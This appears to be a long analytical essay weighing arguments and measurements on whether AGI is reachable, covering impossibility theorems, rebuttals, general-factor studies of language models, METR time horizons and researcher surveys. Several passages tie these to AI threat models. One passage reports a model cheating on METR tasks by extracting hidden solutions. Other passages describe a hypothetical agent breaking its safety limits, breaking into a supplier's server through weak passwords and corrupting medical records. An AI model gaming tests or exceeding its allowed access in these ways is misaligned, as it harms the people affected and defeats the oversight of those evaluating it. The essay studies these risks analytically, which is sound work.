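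Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as we like to the maximum. For example, the machine's shortest program could describe an environment that rewards the agent for behaving exactly like a thermostat and permanently stops rewarding it once it does anything else. If every other environment takes a very long program, a thermostat is nearly optimal. They also showed that AIXI can score close to the minimum if it plans with an unsuitable reference machine.

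Requiring a small, natural reference machine would exclude languages designed to give thermostats high scores, but nobody has found an agreed way to decide which machine is the natural one. Superhuman adaptable intelligence has a similar problem, since which system counted as the faster learner depended on the weights given to folding laundry and folding proteins.

So the measure doesn't rank minds objectively, whether human or machine. This has little bearing on how dangerous an agent is, because changing the reference machine changes only the weights, not V(π, μ). For example, whether an agent can empty a bank account doesn't depend on the choice of reference machine.

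### "The Relativity of AGI"

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, accepts that generality depends on the choice of tasks and builds that dependence into a definition. He writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B) for the claim that agent A is an AGI relative to a set of tasks T, a probability distribution μ over those tasks, a measure of performance Π and a budget B of resources such as computing, memory and time. The claim is true if the agent satisfies nine axioms:

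| Axiom | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Reach a set score on a randomly drawn task with high probability |
| Adaptivity | Reach a set score on a new task after limited practice |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks after experience with earlier ones than without it |
| Compositionality | Usually manage two tasks in combination if it can manage each alone, without an explosive rise in resources |
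| Robustness | Lose little performance when a task changes in permitted ways |
| Autonomy | Pursue high-level goals without reprogramming for each one |
| Tool use | Do better on average with tools than without them |
| Calibration | Report a level of confidence that matches how often it succeeds |
| Constraint adherence | Rarely break the limits set for it, including safety limits, while performing well |

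The axioms are demanding, and many people would fail the calibration one because they are overconfident. The last axiom matters for threat models because, under it, an agent that broke its safety limits whenever this was to its advantage would not be an AGI in Majumdar's sense, however capable it was. A proof that nothing satisfies all nine axioms would therefore not rule out such an agent.

His first results show that an agent can qualify under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. Suppose the breadth axiom allows failure on 5 percent of tasks, and an agent succeeds at every task it currently meets. If the mix changes so that a task it can't do comes up 6 percent of the time, the agent no longer qualifies. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but his proof uses a change larger than the allowed failure rate. The agent in this example would still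 qualify after a 1 percent change, though one already close to the limit could tolerate less change. The proof of a companion theorem, that universal robustness is impossible, has a similar gap because it works only if the robustness axiom allows no failures.

Another theorem concerns transfer. If an agent trains on n tasks and keeps an amount of information I about them, the expected gap between its average score on those tasks and its true average is at most √(2I/n). With I = 50 and n = 10,000, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula limits the expected error in using training scores to estimate the agent's true average, and the limit gets tighter with more tasks. It doesn't set a ceiling on what the agent can learn, although Majumdar takes it to rule out unbounded generalisation.

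The paper claims that no program can read an agent's code and always report correctly whether the agent is an AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine whether any given program has it.

No program can correctly certify, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. For any program X, we can build an agent that first runs X and then, if X finishes, behaves like an AGI. This agent is an AGI if and only if X finishes, so a perfect certifier could also determine whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every X.

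Majumdar assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions and that a computer can simulate how they interact. He also assumes that at least one permitted agent is not an AGI and at least one is, so the theorem can't be evidence that AGI is impossible.

The proof also fits his own definition badly. His agents must stay within a fixed budget, while Rice's theorem covers programs with no such limit. If the budget allows an hour per task, a certifier can stop any agent still running after an hour and record a failure, whether or not X would eventually have finished. Checking every task could still take far too long, but testers can check a random sample. An agent that succeeds at 990 of 1,000 tasks drawn from μ almost certainly succeeds at more than 95 percent of them overall.

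Majumdar concludes that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on an AI certifying that its successor is an AGI. But I. J. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require such certification. An AI could write ten candidate successors, keep the one that solves the most research problems, and repeat the process without proving anything about them. Majumdar accepts that an agent can improve on the tasks it observes.

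His framework supports one of the worries behind threat models. He argues that a guarantee of safe behaviour, like a claim of generality, holds only for a stated distribution of tasks. The software agent might stay within its limits in every test and still encounter a situation after release that the tests didn't cover, such as a locked file and a supplier with weak passwords.

### The Ingenia theorem

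van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a stronger claim. They say they have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They accept that the mind may be a form of computation, so they don't deny that an artificial mind is possible in principle. They deny that anyone could build one in a realistic amount of time by training it on human behaviour.

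Their argument follows a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the things people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given length K, that satisfies

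Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the behaviours that a human might show in s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is in B_s. The extra term ε(n) can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 2 of 8 behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. With situations of 100 bits and ε(n) = 1/n^2, Dr. Ingenia's program would have to succeed only 25.01 percent of the time, and she would only need a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

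A problem is intractable if no method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, n. Even when n is only 100, a method that takes n^3 steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2^n needs more than 10^30.

The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver is given examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true.

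Suppose some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning. We give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. M returns a program, which we test on fresh examples. We repeat this several times and keep the best program. If a perfect program exists, M will with high probability find one that beats chance. If none exists, no program M returns can beat chance. We can therefore tell the two cases apart from the test results, which gives us a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Because that problem has no fast solution, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M can't exist.

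They conclude from this that it is false and misleading to call AGI inevitable in the foreseeable future, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that building the mind piece by piece won't help, because if making the pieces and joining them were both tractable, building the whole would be too. They also say that when a system seems human-like, its testers haven't tested it critically enough. Testing more critically may be sensible, but this position makes the theorem's practical claim hard to test, because a system's success would be taken only as evidence that the test was inadequate.

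#### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the main weakness is a change in the meaning of D during the argument. When Dr. Ingenia first appears, D describes human behaviour. In the reduction, however, M has to learn from the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a fast program can sample. A method might learn human behaviour very well but be useless on those examples, in which case M would no longer solve the hard problem and the proof would fail.

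If we read AI-by-Learning as requiring a method that works on every such distribution, the proof succeeds, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything that fast programs can generate. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. The proof does not depend on the examples being about people.

Guerzhoy shows this by replacing AGI in the proof with the task of classifying the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify them, yet machines have done this well since 2012. The same substitution works for the trivial task of deciding whether a picture is brighter or darker than a set level.

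The mistake is to confuse the worst case with an actual one. Guerzhoy compares it to SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT is intractable in general but easy for formulas in which every clause has just two terms. Showing that human behaviour is hard to learn therefore takes an argument about human behaviour, just as showing that a particular formula is hard takes an argument about that formula.

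He sees two barriers to repairing the proof. First, "human-like" needs a precise mathematical definition, because a reduction can't apply to an undefined distribution. Human behaviour is highly structured. A person playing chess almost always makes legal moves, for example, and this alone excludes most distributions. Second, a learner whose inductive biases suit the problem can succeed where a blind search would fail, as happened with the networks that first did well on ImageNet. Nobody knows whether suitable biases for human-level AI exist or whether engineers will find them, but a proof of impossibility would have to rule them all out.

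A defender might point to the hardest parts of human behaviour. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, perhaps including ones designed to be impossible to learn from their results, such as encryption. Guerzhoy answers that such a procedure may be easy to learn if the data include the written steps. If someone removes the steps, the problem becomes artificial. No learner, human or machine, could predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that it never sees.

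van Rooij and colleagues do have a partial answer, which is that D in their proof isn't completely arbitrary, because a fast program has to be able to sample it. Guerzhoy discusses this and replies that the restriction still admits countless distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. In a later article written for psychologists, van Rooij restates the conclusion in stronger terms, saying that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. The main argument there takes the theorem as established and doesn't address the switch in the meaning of D.

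Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. But an argument that AGI isn't inevitable doesn't show that it's unlikely, because people often succeed at things without first having a procedure that guarantees success.

#### Whether the theorem would rule out people

In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) raises the problem of human existence directly. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, either something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth or a basic assumption of complexity theory is wrong. That assumption, P ≠ NP, is that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it, and Guerzhoy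 thinks doubting it would be more reasonable than believing the unlikely event happened.

This works against the claim that human-level language is intractable to produce by any physical means. It is less decisive against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution didn't have to reproduce an existing pattern of behaviour, and whatever it produced became human behaviour.

Children are a better counterexample. A child adopted into another country learns from a limited number of examples to speak and behave as people do there, and does far better than chance. If the theorem covered human behaviour, it would rule out the child's learning as well. This holds even if evolution has given the child a brain already suited to the task, because Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same head start.

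Even a repaired theorem would only show how the problem's difficulty grows as situations become more complex. It wouldn't establish how hard the problem is at the size people deal with, which a brain of fixed size can handle.

The theorem also concerns imitating humans, which most threat models don't require. An agent looking for security flaws gets feedback from whether its attacks on the software succeed, and it gains nothing from imitating human choices. A "decoy" can also be dangerous. van Rooij and colleagues say that current systems sometimes fool people into thinking they are sentient, and such a system might also persuade a clerk to reset a password.

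### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They reject the assumption that the mind could be a form of computation. A computer works by running mathematical models, so to match human intelligence it would need a model that reproduces what the brain and nervous system do. These are complex systems, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that no one can model such systems well enough to run them on a computer.

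Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with simpler ones such as the solar system, where a few bodies obey fixed laws and astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. In a complex system, the parts change how they interact, energy constantly flows through, and the surroundings alter how everything behaves. Many are also non-ergodic, which means their past isn't a representative sample of their future. Past throws of a die are representative, so a learner can estimate the odds from them, but a model trained on ten years of calm markets may fail in the first week of a financial crisis. Landgrebe and Smith think conversation is like the market, since any remark can change what the speakers are talking about and what they want. They conclude that machines won't master human language.

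One objection is that engineers don't need to understand the brain to build something intelligent, because a neural network can learn its own model from data. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a trained network is still a mathematical model and still depends on the future resembling its training data.

Landgrebe and Smith have a harder time answering the objection that a model can reproduce the way a system behaves even if it is useless for predicting it. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day next year, but a weather simulation run for a year will produce realistic storms, just not the ones that occur. Similarly, an AI only has to say something sensible, not predict what a particular person would say next. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no computable process can do that, and the lack of an exact model of the brain doesn't show it.

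Since the book was published, language models have begun to hold long conversations on subjects that nobody chose in advance, which is also evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's claim about language. They could reply that these systems only recombine patterns and will eventually fail in a new situation. But people sometimes fail in new situations too, so Landgrebe and Smith would need to measure how much worse the machines do, and that measurement would not be a mathematical proof of impossibility.

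Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a computer, so their argument, unlike a proof about what can be learned, wouldn't also rule out human intelligence. But this makes the argument depend on a disputed claim about the brain. If some computable process could do approximately what the brain does, the brain's complexity would be no obstacle to human-level AI.

The title's conclusion also depends on the claim that machines can't rule without human-level intelligence. But Gubrud's automated war machine, for example, doesn't need anything like a human mind. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that computers do well in closed settings with fixed rules. Software is one of those settings, because engineers designed it to follow exact instructions. By Landgrebe and Smith's account, then, machines should succeed at finding a flaw in a supplier's server.

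## Measurements of AI models: whether abilities rise together and whether they hit a limit

Blake Richards thought that an AI could become very good at programming without becoming good at manipulating people. Measurements can help show whether abilities develop separately in this way. Psychologists have studied the same question in humans since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, explained the pattern. Researchers now apply his method to language models, comparing scores across models instead of people.

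### How to extract a general factor from a table of scores

Suppose four models take three tests, each scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The correlation between two tests is 1 when their scores rise exactly in step, and 0 when there is no such trend. Maths has a correlation of 0.8 with both coding and persuasion, which have a correlation of 0.6 with each other.

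We then rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, equals 1. The three tests together have a variance of 3. The last step is to find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Equal weights of 1/√3 are very nearly the best choice here, and they give a sum with variance

(3 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6)) / 3 ≈ 2.47.

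One number per model therefore accounts for 2.47/3, or 82 percent, of the variance in the table. If the tests were unrelated, no weighted sum could account for more than a third. Statisticians call this method principal component analysis. Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each, so percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

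The 82 percent describes how the models differ from each other, not how they compare with people. If all four models scored zero on a fourth test that involved folding laundry, that test would have no variance and would drop out of the calculation. Scores on chess and laundry could also be perfectly correlated across models even if the best model beat every human at chess and couldn't fold a towel. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a jagged profile, in which a system is far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others.

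### What the studies of language models found

The first two studies both found that abilities tend to rise together, but they differed on how many factors underlie them. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). These factors were correlated, so a model with better comprehension tended to reason better too. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one dominant factor and a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing.

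Later studies mostly find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found no second factor larger than random data would produce. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70 percent of the variance to one factor, though up to three factors passed the same comparison with random data. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest share of the variance for one factor, but from a small sample. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a lower share and uses a wider mix of tests, including computer use, video and games.

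| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of the variance that the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Drawn from a set of 39 | About half |

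In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent.

Epoch AI also compared 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.79 between those in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between those in different categories. We can therefore use models' ranking on a maths test to predict their ranking on a coding test nearly as well as their ranking on another maths test.

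This is evidence against a strong version of Richards's view, in which every skill develops separately. It is much weaker evidence about his own example, because these studies mainly test knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. None of the five tests behind Krakauer's 90 percent figure measures manipulation.

### One ability, or many that developers raise together

Some of the correlation comes from mixing old models with new ones. Early models were bad at everything and recent ones are good at most things, so any two tests will rank them similarly. Krakauer corrected for this by taking each model's score and subtracting the score that a steady trend would predict for its release date. The largest factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, leaving much of the correlation in place.

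Model size, like release date, is a possible common cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the largest factor in the study by Burnell and colleagues had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the model. Models also learn from much the same text, and their developers know which benchmarks the public will look at.

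A high correlation between scores doesn't show that there is one underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two kinds of world that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want them all.

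Epoch finds a little evidence for the contingent world in the variation that the general component doesn't explain. A second component, barely distinguishable from noise, gives high scores to models that do well at agentic tasks and badly at vision and advanced maths. The highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and apparently invested less in advanced maths, at which its models were not exceptional.

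Krakauer goes further and argues that AI models are becoming more specialised. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance in scores on four tests, compared with 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onward. But the later group contains only four models, and he acknowledges that so few can't confirm a second factor.

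He also subtracts the general factor and finds that the leftover scores on different tests mostly have negative correlations, averaging −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. However, the method would produce an average near −1/4 anyway, because when five tests have nearly equal weights, each model's five leftovers must add up to about zero. The individual pairs are more informative. Leftover scores on competition maths and graduate-level science are still positively correlated (+0.59), while models that do better at school arithmetic than the general factor predicts tend to do worse than predicted on that science test (−0.80).

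In a deep world, dangerous abilities improve along with the others. A company that trains its model to be a better chemistry tutor also makes it a better hacker, even if it didn't intend to, so a jump in any major ability is a reason to test for all the dangerous ones. In a contingent world, a developer could leave out a dangerous ability by not training for it. Leaving out pathogen design would be easier than leaving out hacking, because finding security flaws is close to ordinary programming, which nearly every developer wants to improve.

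A single score can't replace those tests in either case. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, despite being very capable in their own field. It publishes a separate index for cyber abilities, using many tests that the general one leaves out.

### Jagged profiles and the software around a model

Hendrycks and colleagues measure models against people, so their method can reveal a weakness that all models share. They divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of their AGI score: general knowledge, reading and writing, maths, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned the full 10 percent for maths and nothing for storing long-term memories.

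Stronger models have come out since, so the totals are out of date. Any total also hides how a system scored on each ability. A system could score 90 percent by being perfect at nine abilities and completely lacking the tenth, or by being slightly weak at all ten. Abilities can be uneven within a single occupation too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the software that serves models to users.

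Developers can often work around a missing ability. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can write notes to a file and read them the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. The warning is fair when the question is whether a system is AGI, but the software agent from the earlier example could still save a stolen password in the same file and use it a week later. A weakness protects people only if the threat needs the missing ability and nothing available can substitute for it. Being unable to process speech would stop an AI from running a live telephone scam, but not from breaking into a server.

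A model's harness, the software that passes it inputs, carries out its actions and manages what stays in its context, can affect its score enough to change the conclusion about its abilities. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's test series, consists of small interactive games without instructions. In March 2026 the best frontier model scored about half a percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike, while the other used features that OpenAI had designed for managing long contexts.

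The foundation uses the 62.7 percent figure to compare models, which makes sense because it keeps the software constant. The 99.9 percent figure matters more for assessing a threat, since an attacker will use whatever software works best. A low score with a standard harness shows only that the model failed with that harness.

### Opposite verdicts on the same evidence

In their 2026 Nature essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus disagree in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say the essay relies heavily on benchmark results and treats success at the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as evidence of AGI.

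Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that Turing tests and benchmarks are easy to game. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test years ago by using conversational tricks on inexpert judges, and developers now train models on benchmark questions or close imitations of them. They add that a model can reach the same answer as a person through a very different process. In one experiment, language models often gave news outlets the same reliability ratings as human judges did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident.

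A supporter of the Nature essay could reply that people also prepare for exams with past papers, and that a machine doesn't have to think like a person to be as intelligent as one. The second reply has some force. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never seen, but deny that this was abstraction. But if a system keeps succeeding on new cases, we have little reason to expect it to fail just because it works differently inside.

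Their better evidence is about behaviour. They cite medical studies in which models still gave correct answers after researchers removed key information, which suggests that the models relied on other cues. The models also became unstable when the questions changed slightly. Such findings identify conditions under which a high score is no longer a guide to performance.

The two sides disagree more about how much reliability "general" requires than about what models can do. Marcus also co-authored the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, under which GPT-5 scored more than 50 percent. The same disagreement appears outside academia. R&D World quotes Brockman calling current models "very jagged" but still putting himself at 70 to 80 percent of the way to AGI, while Marcus points to models that draw five hands when asked for three and says the whole framing is wrong.

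The evidence about reliability is the useful part of this dispute for a threat model. An overconfident agent is less likely to complete a plan that needs a hundred sound judgements, but more likely to cause an accident, for instance by assuming it may use a password just because it found one.

### Compounding errors and long tasks

Some critics accept that models are improving but expect them to hit a limit. The index shows no sign of one so far. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. LeCun argues that language models will fail at long tasks anyway, and Goldfeder and colleagues repeat his argument in their case for superhuman adaptable intelligence.

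A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course. In a 2024 lecture, LeCun gave the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct as

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, (1 − e)^n is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. With n = 1,000, roughly two pages of text, it is about 0.004 percent. The formula assumes that e stays the same, that errors are independent, and that a model can never recover from an error.

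#### What METR measured

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

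*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder, 2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 240-fold in about three years.

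These figures don't refute the formula mathematically, because e, the error rate per step, can differ between models. If we count each minute of human work as one step, GPT-4's horizon corresponds to an e of about 16 percent and Mythos Preview's to about 0.07 percent. If e can keep falling, the formula sets no limit on task length, so LeCun would need a separate argument that e will stop falling.

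Another of METR's results counts against the formula itself. METR runs each agent six times on every task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors occurred at random and at the same rate on every task, the agent would have a 40 to 63 percent chance of success on each of these tasks, and would succeed in all six runs on at most about 7 percent of them. Its failures seem to come more from lacking particular abilities than from accumulated slips, as would be expected if its abilities were jagged.

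#### How error correction changes the calculation

The weakest assumption is that a model can't recover from errors. Suppose an agent with e = 0.01 tests its work after every ten steps and redoes those ten if the test fails. Each block of ten succeeds about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10), so it takes 1.1 attempts on average. If the tests catch every error, the agent always completes a 100-step task correctly, in about 111 steps on average. With such tests, a longer task takes proportionally more steps but is no less likely to succeed. If the tests miss one error in twenty, the agent still completes the 100-step task correctly about 95 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent without tests.

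Real agents seem to benefit from this. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

An agent can correct a mistake only if it can notice and undo it. Programming makes both unusually easy, since a crash reveals the error and the programmer can restore the previous version. METR's tasks also make correction easier, because they have clear instructions and a computer can score them.

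#### How far the horizons can be trusted

The newest horizons are also very uncertain. Lee gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden solutions. The cheating also matters for threat models because it is evidence of a tendency to get around obstacles.

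The figures also don't carry over directly to ordinary work. METR's human testers were new to each task, so a person who already knew the project would usually be faster. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to other tasks, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that company data on real research tasks give 80 percent horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments, but even a large error in them would leave a wide gap.

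In November 2026, METR's researchers added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. We would expect roughly this from the arithmetic of error correction, since an agent can't run a test to find out whether a research idea is good.

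#### Where the formula still applies to a threat

LeCun's formula remains a good guide when one mistake ends the attempt. If an intruder has a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm at each of 100 steps, it stays hidden to the end only 37 percent of the time. This makes threat models that need a long, secret campaign less probable. The effect is weaker if the attacker can try repeatedly. If it makes five independent attempts and the defenders learn nothing from the failures, at least one attempt would succeed about 90 percent of the time.

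The software agent in the earlier example can get into the supplier's server without a secret campaign, by trying one password after another until one works. An alarm that goes off after the agent has corrupted the medical records comes too late to prevent the harm.

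## Surveys and position papers: whether AGI can be reached and whether research should aim at it

Measurements of current models can't settle whether anyone will build AGI, so critics also appeal to what AI researchers expect and want. A 2025 survey seems to support two objections, that AGI is out of reach and that research should aim elsewhere.

### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened 24 experienced researchers to report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) also surveyed its wider community to accompany the report and received 475 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

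*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) quotes survey results in which 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Asked about priorities, 77 percent chose designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile "over the direct pursuit of AGI", and the other 23 percent preferred pursuing AGI directly.

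The first result is about a method, so a respondent who expected a new kind of model to reach AGI within ten years would still belong to the 76 percent. The survey therefore doesn't fully support Salvaggio's title. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. Some respondents may have pictured larger models trained on more text, while others may have included the reasoning models that had begun to appear in late 2024. All of them answered before the models of 2026 existed.

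The 76 percent may also be drawn from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent answered those on embodied AI, where AAAI warns of self-selection. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76 percent represents about 110 to 200 people.

The second result compares two compatible aims. A laboratory can pursue AGI and also refuse to release anything with an unacceptable risk, and most laboratories say they do both. The 77 percent therefore expressed a priority, and perhaps few of them thought AGI research should stop. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70 percent opposed pausing the research until safety mechanisms exist, while 82 percent wanted public control of any AGI that a private company builds. RTInsights'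 *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* suggests that some of the 70 percent may have opposed a pause because they thought it unenforceable. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Slowing is a milder demand than a pause, so the two figures don't show that researchers changed their minds.

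### How the definition changes the date

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, avoids the word AGI and asks about two milestones. The first, high-level machine intelligence, is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labour, is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, the researchers as a group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

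The order of these dates is strange because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants answered one question and others answered the other, so no single researcher made this mistake. But two groups from the same population gave answers 69 years apart to questions that should have had nearly the same answer. Perhaps people think of benchmarks when asked about tasks, but of nurses and judges when asked about occupations.

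AI Impacts ran its newest survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042, and that the date for all occupations moved to 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap between the two dates is still so large. Only about 10 percent of the researchers it invited replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses, and employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

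Each forecast date also depends on how the survey responses are analysed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a curve to the three pairs of year and probability that each respondent gives, then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement. For example, if one researcher puts the chance of AI doing every task by 2042 at 90 percent and another puts it at 10 percent, averaging the two gives 50 percent, which neither of them forecast.

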